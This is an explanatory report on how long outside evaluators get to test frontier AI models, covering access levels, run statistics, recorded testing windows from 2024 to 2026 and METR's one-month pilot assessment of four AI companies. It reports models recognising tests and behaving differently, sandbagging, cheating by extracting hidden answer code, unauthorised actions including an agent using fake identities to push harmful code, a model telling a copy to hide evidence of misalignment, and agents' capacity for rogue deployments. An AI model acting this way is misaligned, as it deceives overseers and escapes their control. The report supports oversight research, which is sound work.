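# Time-limited access for outside auditors of frontier AI models

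## What an access window is and why its length matters

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers mostly keep them on servers they control and decide who may use them. Before a release, a developer usually tests whether the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives users or acts outside its instructions. Several developers also let outsiders run such tests. An evaluator is an organisation separate from the developer that tests a model or examines the developer's safety practices.

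An access window is the period during which a developer gives an outside evaluator access, counted from the first working access to the last. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026), a paper on placing evaluators inside AI companies, describes three ways to set its length. A fixed window ends on an agreed date, a flexible window ends when the evaluator has met agreed criteria, such as finishing a set of tests, and a continuous window has no end date. Fixed windows are the easiest to plan for because both sides know how much staff time they are committing. However, someone has to choose the length before the evaluators understand the systems they will examine. If the end date arrives before they finish the planned work, the window has lapsed. If the developer cuts off access before that date, it is called early termination.

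### Evaluations, audits, investigations and inspections

The time an outside auditor needs depends on what they are trying to learn. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluators give the model tasks, often repeating the same task many times, and record the results. They need time mainly to get the tests working on an unfamiliar model and to run enough of them.

An audit checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. This may include testing, but the auditor also has to read internal documents, interview staff and find out whether people follow the written policy. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" and make duration part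 of each. The lowest takes a few weeks and covers one system, the next takes months at least, and the upper two involve a multi-year engagement and continuous verification. They say that auditors with only a few weeks have to take most of what the company tells them at face value. Their sample conclusion for such an audit is suitably limited to the statement that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Developers also keep changing their systems, and Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound finding can become misleading within days or weeks.

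An incident investigation traces the causes of something that has already gone wrong. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the evidence investigators need, including logs of what the AI system did, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools it was using. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, set out how outsiders could investigate a model that had acted against its developer's intentions. Investigators would want to run the models involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. According to The Decoder, METR estimated that a full investigation could take weeks or months, though a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. The right length is especially hard to guess for an incident investigation because nobody knows at the start how much there is to find, and one review at OpenAI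 grew from two planned days to six.

A regulator's inspection differs from all of these because officials have a legal right to enter. They need time to see how a site operates on an ordinary day, and when they visit can matter as much as how long they stay. Charnock and colleagues point out in the September paper that a company that knows the schedule can tidy its documents and prepare its staff. Inspectors of food and drug factories therefore often arrive unannounced, and the United States nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at every power plant.

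### Model access, information and time

Two evaluators with windows of equal length may be able to learn very different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) separates access into three dimensions: what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has.

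One scheme divides model access into three levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model inputs and reads its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. Black-box access may also cover checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training, and "helpful-only" versions, which were never trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word fragment, and lets the evaluator train the model further on their own data. White-box access opens the model's internal states fully. The evaluator can read and alter the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it computes an answer) and decide what any further training rewards.

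These labels vary across the field. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box access" to mean access to a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but not the model's internals, which is roughly what a business has when it builds on another company's model. A contract that promises "grey-box access" therefore needs to list what the evaluator will get.

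Under the January scheme, information covers the training data, how the developer has configured the model for use, the developer's own test results, and the safeguards around the model. The developer may disclose a minimal, substantial or comprehensive amount about each. For internal testing, minimal disclosure might be only an assurance that the company's results do not conflict with the evaluator's, while comprehensive disclosure would include full reports and transcripts.

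From these two dimensions Charnock and colleagues build three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and they then attach a time to each.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time listed | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | At least 20 business days | Minor updates, or models that pose low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | At least 20 business days | Models with a significant jump in capability |
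| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the test results |

The twenty-day minimum comes from a European Union code of practice. It applies to both AL1 and AL2, which is inconsistent with the surrounding text, where AL1 is said to offer "minimal time", too little to repeat tests or design new ones, and AL2 to offer longer windows. Time therefore does little to distinguish the levels, and their names don't mention it. A developer could give an evaluator grey-box access and substantial information for four days and correctly describe the model access and information as those of AL2. The levels also don't specify when the count begins, whether it includes days without a working connection, or who may end the window early. These are minor faults in a scheme meant to help people describe access, but readers can't tell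 from a level alone whether the evaluators had time to use the access and information they were given.

A developer can't freely trade one dimension of access for another. Charnock and colleagues note that internal documents are worth less to evaluators who have no time to read them, and that deeper model access usually takes longer to exploit. Some substitution is possible. Access to output probabilities reduces the statistical noise in each test, so an evaluator can reach the same precision with fewer samples. But evaluators can't reliably find a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off) by reading background documents if finding it requires examining the model's internals.

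### How much of a window is left for testing

Evaluators begin by connecting the model to their own software and checking that the promised versions and settings work. If they work at the developer's offices, they may also need vetting, company laptops and escorts. They then adapt their tests, because a new model may handle tools differently or last year's tasks may be too easy for it. Next, they use prompts, tools or further training to get the model to show the most it can do, which is called elicitation. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

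The runs that count begin only then, and some will fail for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a tool crashing or the scoring program rejecting a correct answer. The evaluators have to find and fix the fault, then rerun the test. During analysis, they read transcripts to work out what the scores mean. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting such work, asks evaluators to look for scoring errors and other confounders, record any change of plan made during the runs, and explain how limits of budget, data, time or access may have affected the result. Finally, the evaluators write the report and the developer reviews it. The developer can correct factual errors and ask for sensitive information to be redacted.

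A short window most limits the middle steps of this sequence. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators with three weeks or less can usually apply existing tests and basic prompting but cannot design new methods, build the software a model needs for long tasks, or repeat tests that failed. Their comparison assumes the same number of staff in short and long windows. A larger team can make up some of the lost time by working on several questions at once, but it still has to run each test before it can finish debugging it.

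Effective evaluation time is the part of a window left for testing after delays, outages, usage limits and report deadlines. Suppose a window lasts fifteen business days. The evaluators can log in on the first day, but the model version they need arrives three days late. An outage takes another day. A usage cap then halves the number of tests they can run for two days, the equivalent of losing one more day. The developer also wants the report four days before the window closes, which leaves six days for testing. The developer could truthfully announce fifteen days of outside testing, and a reader could not tell that the evaluators had tested for only six.

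### What more runs can show

Longer access is valuable partly because it lets evaluators run more tests for rare and serious behaviours, such as a model disabling the software that monitors it. If they never see such a behaviour, they cannot conclude that it never happens, but they can calculate how common it could be and still have been missed.

If the behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it in none of *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%. For large *n*, this bound is close to 3/*n*, an approximation called the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

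Suppose an evaluator can run 20 copies of a test at once, in parallel slots, and each run lasts 16 hours. An evaluator would use runs this long to watch a model carry out a substantial project without supervision. Five full days (120 hours) allow seven complete runs per slot, or 140 in all. Twenty-eight days allow 42 per slot, or 840 in all.

| Full days of running | Complete runs | 95% upper bound if the behaviour never appears | Chance of seeing it at least once if it occurs in 1 run in 200 |
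|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 13.9% | 10% |
| 3 | 80 | 3.7% | 33% |
| 5 | 140 | 2.1% | 50% |
| 28 | 840 | 0.36% | 98.5% |

So with five days of running, a behaviour that occurs once in 200 runs has an even chance of appearing. With 28 days, it would almost certainly appear. The difference matters because a released model may do comparable work millions of times. In a million uses, a rate of 2.1% would mean 21,000 occurrences, and a rate of 0.36% would mean about 3,600.

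The table also shows why delays matter most in short windows. A two-day delay in a five-day window eliminates 60 of 140 runs, or 43%. The same delay in the longer window eliminates 60 of 840 runs, about 7%. If the evaluators discover at the end of the fourth day of the short window that a faulty test has spoiled everything so far, they have one day left, enough for only 20 runs.

These figures are optimistic because they assume that set-up is complete, that the slots run day and night without failures, that the developer does not switch to a new version of the model partway through, and that the evaluators notice the behaviour whenever it occurs. The runs must also be independent and resemble real use, and repeating one task 840 times would reveal little about how the model handles other tasks. A developer that wants a short window could partly make up for the lost time by raising the usage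 limits. An evaluator with 120 slots, for example, would complete 840 runs in five days.

Recent models sometimes recognise that they are in a test and behave differently as a result, a problem that more runs would not solve. Evaluators call this evaluation awareness. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in deception by AI systems, worked with OpenAI to measure its effect on how often the model o3 took covert actions. Apollo's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages.

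The rule of three bounds how often a behaviour occurs under test conditions. If the model behaves better in those conditions than outside them, more runs will give a more precise estimate of the wrong rate. A way to detect or suppress the model's recognition that it is being tested would help, but that depends on the depth of access. The o3 experiment required the researchers to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow. Reading the chain of thought is not enough either. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Mythos Preview, which found signs of evaluation awareness in the model's internal states at a rate of 6.5%, while the model verbalised such suspicions at a rate of only 0.8%. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion, since it would be among the evaluators to receive the deeper access it recommends, but the measurements support the conclusion. Extra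 days may still have some value if evaluators spend them making the tests more realistic, but almost none if they spend them repeating tests the model already recognises.

### Permission and right

Developers have mostly given outside access voluntarily. Brundage and colleagues observe that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding, and that developers have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. A developer that grants a window as a favour can shorten it when a release date moves, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has little reason to protest. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the same weakness in newer plans to bring evaluators inside the companies, under which developers still have considerable control over what outsiders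 see and which risks they investigate.

An access right is a claim to access that the developer cannot withdraw at will, because a contract or a law enforces it. A law can bind a developer that does not want outside auditors, whereas a contract requires the developer's agreement. A developer may sign voluntarily and still be bound afterwards. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, and the blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that no one was forcing the company to do anything. Those assessors have a right to their full time only if the agreements prevent OpenAI from ending access early at will.

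Even when an evaluator has a right to access, the developer must sometimes be able to cut the connection. The evaluator's password may leak, or one of its staff may copy files that the agreement does not cover. Charnock and colleagues include rapid revocation of access among the ordinary security measures for work inside a company. But if the developer can revoke access for any reason it labels security, the evaluator has only permission rather than a right. Those who draft an access right therefore have to decide which grounds justify a suspension, who judges whether they apply, and what happens to the days the evaluator loses.

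## Testing windows before model releases, 2024 to 2026

Outside evaluators have usually had between a few days and three weeks to test a frontier model before its release. The figures are scattered across evaluators' reports and system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The blogger miclchen collected many of them with the help of an AI model in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, and asks readers to check the originals. In the table below, the entries for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, and the entry for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from METR's summary of its evaluation. The other testing dates and durations come from miclchen's list and are less certain.

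Two of the evaluators are government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). SecureBio specialises in biological threats. A dash means these sources do not give the date.

| Model | Evaluator | First access | End of testing | Release | Stated duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 Sept 2024 | 9 Sept 2024 | 12 Sept 2024 | 6 days |
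| GPT-4.5 | METR | – | – | 27 Feb 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | – | – | Feb 2025 | Most work done in one week |
| o3 and o4-mini | METR | – | – | 16 Apr 2025 | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 1 Aug 2025 (preliminary results) | 7 Aug 2025 | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 Sept 2025 | – | 29 Sept 2025 | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 4 Nov 2025 | 14 Nov 2025 (preliminary results) | Nov 2025 | Two weeks |
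| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 Nov 2025 | – | 24 Nov 2025 | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CAISI | – | – | 24 Nov 2025 | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | UK AISI | – | – | 5 Feb 2026 | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI | – | – | 5 Feb 2026 | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 Jan 2026 | – | 5 Feb 2026 | None |
| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 Apr 2026 | 9 Apr 2026 | 23 Apr 2026 | 8 days |
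| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | – | – | Mid-2026 | None |

The durations do not all measure the same thing. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI counted 15 days and METR counted three weeks. Both may be right, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. CAISI's week with Claude Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. SecureBio divided its eight days between two checkpoints of GPT-5.5. UK AISI received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its release, but a research paper that miclchen cites puts the evaluation time at less than a week.

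The 2024 figures are mainly of historical interest. METR found that o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on what they could do. Some red-teaming campaigns of that period lasted much longer than METR's tests. People outside OpenAI tested versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, including about two and a half months before its release on 13 May, but miclchen notes that OpenAI did not state how long any individual had access.

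### Claude Opus 4.6

CAISI, UK AISI and Apollo Research were among the outside organisations that tested Claude Opus 4.6 before Anthropic released it on 5 February 2026. CAISI spent its week testing whether the model could give biology experts accurate protocols and usable ideas in a national security context. UK AISI had three working days. Apollo Research received one checkpoint on Saturday 24 January and another on Monday 26 January, and decided not to give a formal assessment.

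UK AISI focused on whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if its developer used it for that work. The institute found no sabotage in its test tasks. It also compared the model with two predecessors, which suits a short window because evaluators can reuse the same tasks for each model.

| UK AISI's measurement | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions being evaluated, unprompted | 11.4% | 11.0% | 2.3% |
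| Picks out the evaluation from two conversations | 62% | 72% | 80% |
| Recognises a single interaction as an evaluation | 15% | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Refuses safety research tasks | 62% | 60% | 26% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested about a fifth as often as its predecessors, but it was better than they were at telling a test from real use when the testers asked it directly. Anthropic's own experiments on the model's internal states also indicated that it often registered that it was in a test without mentioning it. The drop in mentions therefore doesn't show that evaluation awareness had become less of a problem.

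UK AISI cautioned that the model might still sabotage research extremely rarely, only when highly confident of not being caught, or only after a particular trigger. The testers tried a limited number of scenarios and tested only for research sabotage. Their published summary doesn't give the number of runs, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate how often the model might commit sabotage without the tests revealing it. The testers used an early snapshot of the model but later confirmed that their conclusions appeared to hold for the final version.

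Apollo had a harder question to answer in a similarly short time. Its preliminary testing found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently said that it might be in a test. This differs from UK AISI's 2.3%, presumably because the two organisations use different scenarios and some look more artificial than others. Apollo judged that it would learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. Apollo co-wrote a summary, which Anthropic printed, telling readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

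There were eight working days from the arrival of the second checkpoint through the day before the release. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that its actual window was shorter. Anthropic released the model without the assessment that Apollo would have needed more time to make. It is unclear from the summary whether Apollo asked for more time or whether Anthropic would have delayed the release to provide it.

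Apollo's refusal was more informative than a weak assessment would have been. If Apollo had reported only that it found no egregious misalignment, many readers would have been reassured, even though Apollo had good reason to think the model was behaving differently because it recognised the tests. UK AISI's approach was also defensible, since it published a narrow result along with its limits. Neither organisation answered the more important question of how the model behaves when it believes nobody is testing it.

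Auditors can still make important findings in a short window. According to miclchen, Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo's *Scheming research* page records that it found the snapshot deliberately underperforming, a behaviour called sandbagging. A few clear examples are enough to show that a model sandbags, but ruling it out takes far more testing. As testing time shrinks, evaluators therefore tend to lose the ability to rule out misbehaviour before they lose the ability to detect it.

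Anthropic's own staff were also short of time, and they used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was evaluating it, analyse results and fix problems. A misaligned model used this way could tamper with the measurement of its own abilities. Anthropic thought this risk was not significant for Opus 4.6, but warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they do not fully understand. An outside evaluator with three days is at least as tempted to have a model do its debugging.

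One of Anthropic's trials also suggests that time can strongly affect a result. The company asked PhD-level experts to write a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus with a model's help, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. Participants using Claude Opus 4 had two days and averaged 8.4 failures. Those using Opus 4.6 had three days and averaged 6.6, and those using Opus 4.5 had four days and averaged 5.6. Opus 4.6, the newest model, appeared less helpful than Opus 4.5, but its users had one day less. Anthropic acknowledges that the trial conditions may explain some of the difference. These were the participants' working days rather than an outside evaluator's window, but an evaluator who gets less time with one model than another could wrongly conclude that the first model is weaker.

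### GPT-5

METR had much longer with GPT-5, receiving a first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, four weeks before the release on 7 August. It shared preliminary results with OpenAI on 1 August, leaving OpenAI six days to respond before the release. Miclchen could not establish whether METR kept its access during those six days.

In addition to its standard tests of GPT-5, METR used an AI system to review the model's reasoning, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). The review detected many cases of cheating and helped METR determine that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, which is one of the behaviours that make a reassuring test result hard to trust. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" of questions, and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading.

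That conclusion covered only part of the risk, because METR left out alignment, misuse, persuasion, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, according to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's checklist answers, which are only as reliable as the company giving them. Apollo Research ran 26 evaluations of GPT-5 and found that it behaved deceptively in some scenarios and regularly reasoned about the purpose of the evaluations. Apollo reported these results even though GPT-5, like Opus 4.6 later, was suspicious of its tests.

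The extra weeks may not be the only reason the two cases differed. METR also had information that Apollo is not known to have had for Opus 4.6, and it asked about abilities more than intentions. When a model suspects a test, its abilities are easier to measure than its intentions, provided that it still tries. The extra time did allow METR to run tests, then look for cheating and sandbagging, then put questions to the developer. Three working days leave little time for those steps, whatever the developer is willing to disclose.

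### Models of mid and late 2026

METR's June 2026 summary of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol does not state how long the evaluation took. METR had access to the final checkpoint, a version without guardrails that it calls "railfree", the model's raw chain of thought, and OpenAI's updated answers to a risk questionnaire (METR, 2026). This was good access by the standards of earlier tests, but METR still failed to get a robust measurement.

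METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, it estimated a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate exceeded 270 hours. When it discarded the cheating attempts, the estimate was 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR considered none of these estimates robust.

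With more days, METR might have been able to close the loopholes and rerun the tasks, though it does not blame the length of its window. It instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI also had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR said that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions, but warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

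There is less public evidence on the models that followed. METR's *Updates* page lists a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. The catalogue of model reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* contains none for Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra or Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* describes findings from tests of Astra by Apollo and by UK AISI, which saw the model pursue actions outside its assigned task in a minority of cases. The table above has no rows for these four models, but this does not show that their developers kept the durations secret, because METR's catalogue covers only METR's work and gives publication dates rather than testing periods.

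Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to a Financial Times story cited in Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. UK AISI had tested the model's predecessor, Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had restricted that model to selected US organisations. In its cyber tests, UK AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of 122 runs, and 17 of the actions involved Mythos 5. In one case, an agent used made-up identities to try to get a маintainer to accept harmful code into a real open-source project, but a human rejected the code. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developer's cyber safeguards. Nobody has publicly explained why Anthropic treated Mythos 5.1 differently.

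### Whether windows have become shorter

Testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time before releases than they used to, in some cases days instead of weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They also complained that they often had to share a single endpoint, the connection through which their software sends requests to the model, and that its usage limits prevented large or thorough evaluations.

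Sharing an endpoint can limit testing as much as an early end date does. If one evaluator could finish its tests in five days using the endpoint alone, four evaluators with equally large tests would each need twenty days when sharing it equally. None of the four would finish in a ten-day window.

The disclosed durations neither confirm nor refute the complaint. METR's windows lengthened from about a week in late 2024 and early 2025 to about three weeks for o3 and GPT-5, then fell to two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR's summary for GPT-5.6 Sol gives no duration. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, eight days with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. This apparent decline, which the refusal over Mythos 5.1 reinforces, involves only one agency and one developer, and the three-day figure covers only the agency's tests for misalignment.

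The best data on a wider group of companies come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI developers on safety. It asked them for the longest period of continuous access any outside evaluator had before a release. The answers from mid-2025 were more than two weeks for OpenAI's o3 and more than three weeks for a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Elon Musk's company xAI had commissioned no outside tests. In late 2025, the answers were between two and three weeks for GPT-5, between three and five weeks for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more than five weeks for xAI's Grok-4. The institute had no comparable information for Meta, DeepSeek or Alibaba.

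The companies reported most of these figures themselves, and the longest windows are the hardest to check because Google, xAI and Zhipu did not name the evaluators who received them. Outsiders therefore cannot ask those evaluators how they used the time. No named evaluator has documented a window longer than METR's with GPT-5. The survey also covered only each company's longest window, so a developer that gave one evaluator five weeks and the rest three days would report five weeks.

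The survey also covered usage limits. OpenAI, Google and xAI gave evaluators higher limits than ordinary customers, and Google said it set them according to each partner's needs. Zhipu reported no limits. The survey did not ask whether several evaluators shared one allowance, the specific problem the testers complained about a year later.

Confidentiality may explain some of the gaps. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. Under one extract, the terms of the agreement are confidential information, so an assessor who signed it might need OpenAI's permission to reveal how many days it had been promised. The extracts contain no minimum testing period.

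The public figures are too few and too selective to establish a trend across the industry. They come from evaluators and developers who chose to publish them, mix working days with calendar days, and cover different kinds of test. The testers' complaint is more direct evidence that windows have shortened, but Axios did not identify the testers or models, or give the durations. Still, every duration stated in the table is shorter than the twenty business days that a European Union code gives as appropriate for most such tests.

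### Developers' reasons for short windows

Developers have rarely explained the length of a particular window. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, as quoted by miclchen, Anthropic conceded that it had given outside testers the model at "fairly short notice" and needed a "very rapid turnaround". Developers are under commercial pressure to keep testing short because a finished model earns nothing until its release, and competitors may release theirs first. The developer bears the cost of each additional week of testing, while much of the benefit goes to people outside the company.

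Supporting evaluators also takes work. The developer has to keep an unreleased model running reliably, control who can reach it, and answer questions while its engineers are preparing for the launch. Anthropic has said working with METR required significant scientific and engineering support from its staff. OpenAI says sensitive access, such as access to models without safety training, requires strict security measures. Since the incidents of 2026, developers also have reason to worry about what a model might do during an outside test. Ticong reports that Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations after its models acted on real systems.

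Some tests may be impractical for outsiders however long their access lasts. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous it could become if someone trained it further for harmful purposes. The company argued that few organisations outside the major developers had the infrastructure for such experiments, so it ran them itself and asked outside assessors to review the methods and evidence over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final experiments in response to the assessors' recommendations. Reviewing a developer's experiments is a reasonable use of limited time when assessors would otherwise spend most of it building infrastructure, but it leaves them dependent on the developer's results.

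A more fundamental difficulty is that the final version of a model exists only shortly before its release, so evaluators who start earlier test a different version. Anthropic found that, among snapshots from different points in Opus 4.6's training, some performed better on weapons-related tests and others on cyber or autonomy tests. A developer can reasonably object that two months spent testing an early snapshot would not establish what the released model can do.

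Because expert red-teaming and human trials take longer than automated tests, Anthropic ran them on an earlier snapshot of Opus 4.6. It then compared the snapshot's automated test scores with those of the released model and concluded that their dangerous capabilities were comparable. A developer could offer outside evaluators the same arrangement, letting them do their slower work on an early snapshot and use the last few days to check whether the findings still hold. The late arrival of the final version is therefore a good reason to keep the final check short, but not to limit evaluators to a few days in total.

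Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, gave Axios a less charitable explanation. Developers share their private models voluntarily, he said. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side." He thought short windows, limited access and expensive benchmarks all followed from this. He could be right without developers acting in bad faith, and the practical obstacles may also be real.

### Testing during training

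Some evaluators think the release date is the wrong deadline. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, argued in July 2026 that external release was no longer the important barrier for harm. Axios quoted him as saying that a "smart misaligned model will cause harm during training or internal evals already." METR had argued in a January 2025 post that testing before deployment is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk.

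The argument depends on what a model does before its public release. During training, a developer may let it run code and use tools. Staff may then use it for months of real work, including work on its successor. A model that pursued its own goals could cause damage throughout this period, and an evaluator who arrived two weeks before release could only find out afterwards. The danger became concrete in July 2026, when OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during safety testing.

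Outside testing of GPT-5 had already come too late for this purpose. According to the Future of Life Institute, outsiders finished their safety tests after OpenAI had deployed the model broadly inside the company. xAI and Zhipu reported that their outside tests had finished before broad internal use. In METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, some of the most worrying evidence came from incidents that OpenAI had found by monitoring its own internal use of the model, including attempts by the model to instruct another copy to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR would be more worried if such incidents became much rarer in future models, because the models might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR thinks a traditional evaluation before release can't settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

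The case for testing during training is weaker for misuse. An outsider who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon usually can't use the model until the developer releases it or someone steals it. For these risks, a testing window just before release is still well timed, and it lets evaluators test a version close to the one users will get. Testing during training therefore supplements testing before release.

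Earlier testing also has drawbacks. The model keeps changing, so evaluators have to repeat their work or show that old results still apply, and the developer has to support them for months instead of days. If a model can break out of a test, outsiders who test it earlier also need strong containment earlier. Chan said that earlier testing, tighter isolation and monitoring would all help, but he thought it would still be hard to build a secure container for something much smarter than its builders.

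Even so, access during training would ease the problem that Apollo had with Opus 4.6. Evaluators could try experiments on early snapshots and, if the model recognised the experiments, build better ones before the release date was close. There is some precedent. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers its systems at several stages of development, along with internal security information and early safeguards, and that it had changed its defences because of their findings. Evaluators who work inside a developer could follow a model in the same way. A year later, however, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before its release, so even evaluators who had worked with a developer through several stages of development could not count on getting the next model.

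## METR's one-month assessment of four companies in early 2026

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR tried a form of access that was not tied to a model release. It examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time and asked whether the AI agents working inside these companies could escape their control. An AI agent is a model that uses tools, such as a code editor, to carry out tasks with little supervision. METR published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

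METR had set out the idea in its *Progress Report* (2025) for September to November, which proposed assessing each company periodically "as an entity", instead of one model at a time, and combining the results into public reports on the whole industry. METR's evaluation of GPT-5 inspired the plan. METR thought it could make good use of about $5 million for this work in 2026.

### How the pilot worked

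METR and the companies had no established template, so they worked out the process as they went. The law firm Neal & Leroy (2026) advised METR on structuring the pilot and negotiating the agreements.

| Stage | Date | What METR did | What a company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | Before access | Negotiated terms | Decline to take part |
| Access | 16 February to 16 March | Tested internal models and gathered information | Leave without public notice |
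| Private reports | After access | Wrote a separate report for each company | Leave without public notice |
| Approval | After the private reports | Asked which non-public facts it could publish | Redact or anonymise facts, or leave without public notice before approving any |
| Courtesy draft | One week before planned publication | Sent each company the unfinished public report | Comment, but not block it |
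| Publication | 19 May | Published a report of over 300 pages | No right to stop it |

Under these agreements, none of the companies had a right to approve the industry-wide report. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, some of which had required it to submit evaluation reports for approval. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol the following month, however, OpenAI could still block some conclusions.

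During the window, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used them, how the companies monitored them and how fast progress was going. METR ran four of its own benchmarks and two others. It also set the agents eight open-ended challenges, which according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) ranged from hacking METR's own infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

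The window contained 20 business days, not counting the US public holiday on which it opened. That matches the minimum in the European Union's code of practice, but the code's minimum is for testing a single model, and METR had four companies to examine. METR could work on the companies in parallel, whereas one team taking them in turn would have had five days for each. Some of its evidence also didn't depend on the window, such as tests of public models and the system cards that developers had already published. It also used the findings of a METR researcher who had tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, in a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee had proposed.

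METR published its public report nine weeks after the access window ended. In that time, METR finished the private reports, the companies decided which facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The month of access made up less than a third of the 92 days from the start of the window to publication. This order of work was sensible because METR could spend the whole month gathering evidence and write afterwards.

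METR sent the courtesy draft too late for it to change much. The draft was a notice and did not ask for approval, though METR made minor corrections and added some information in response to comments. By then, a company had already approved its non-public facts and could no longer withdraw silently. If it disliked how METR had used those facts, it could still argue about accuracy.

### What a month of access could establish

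METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

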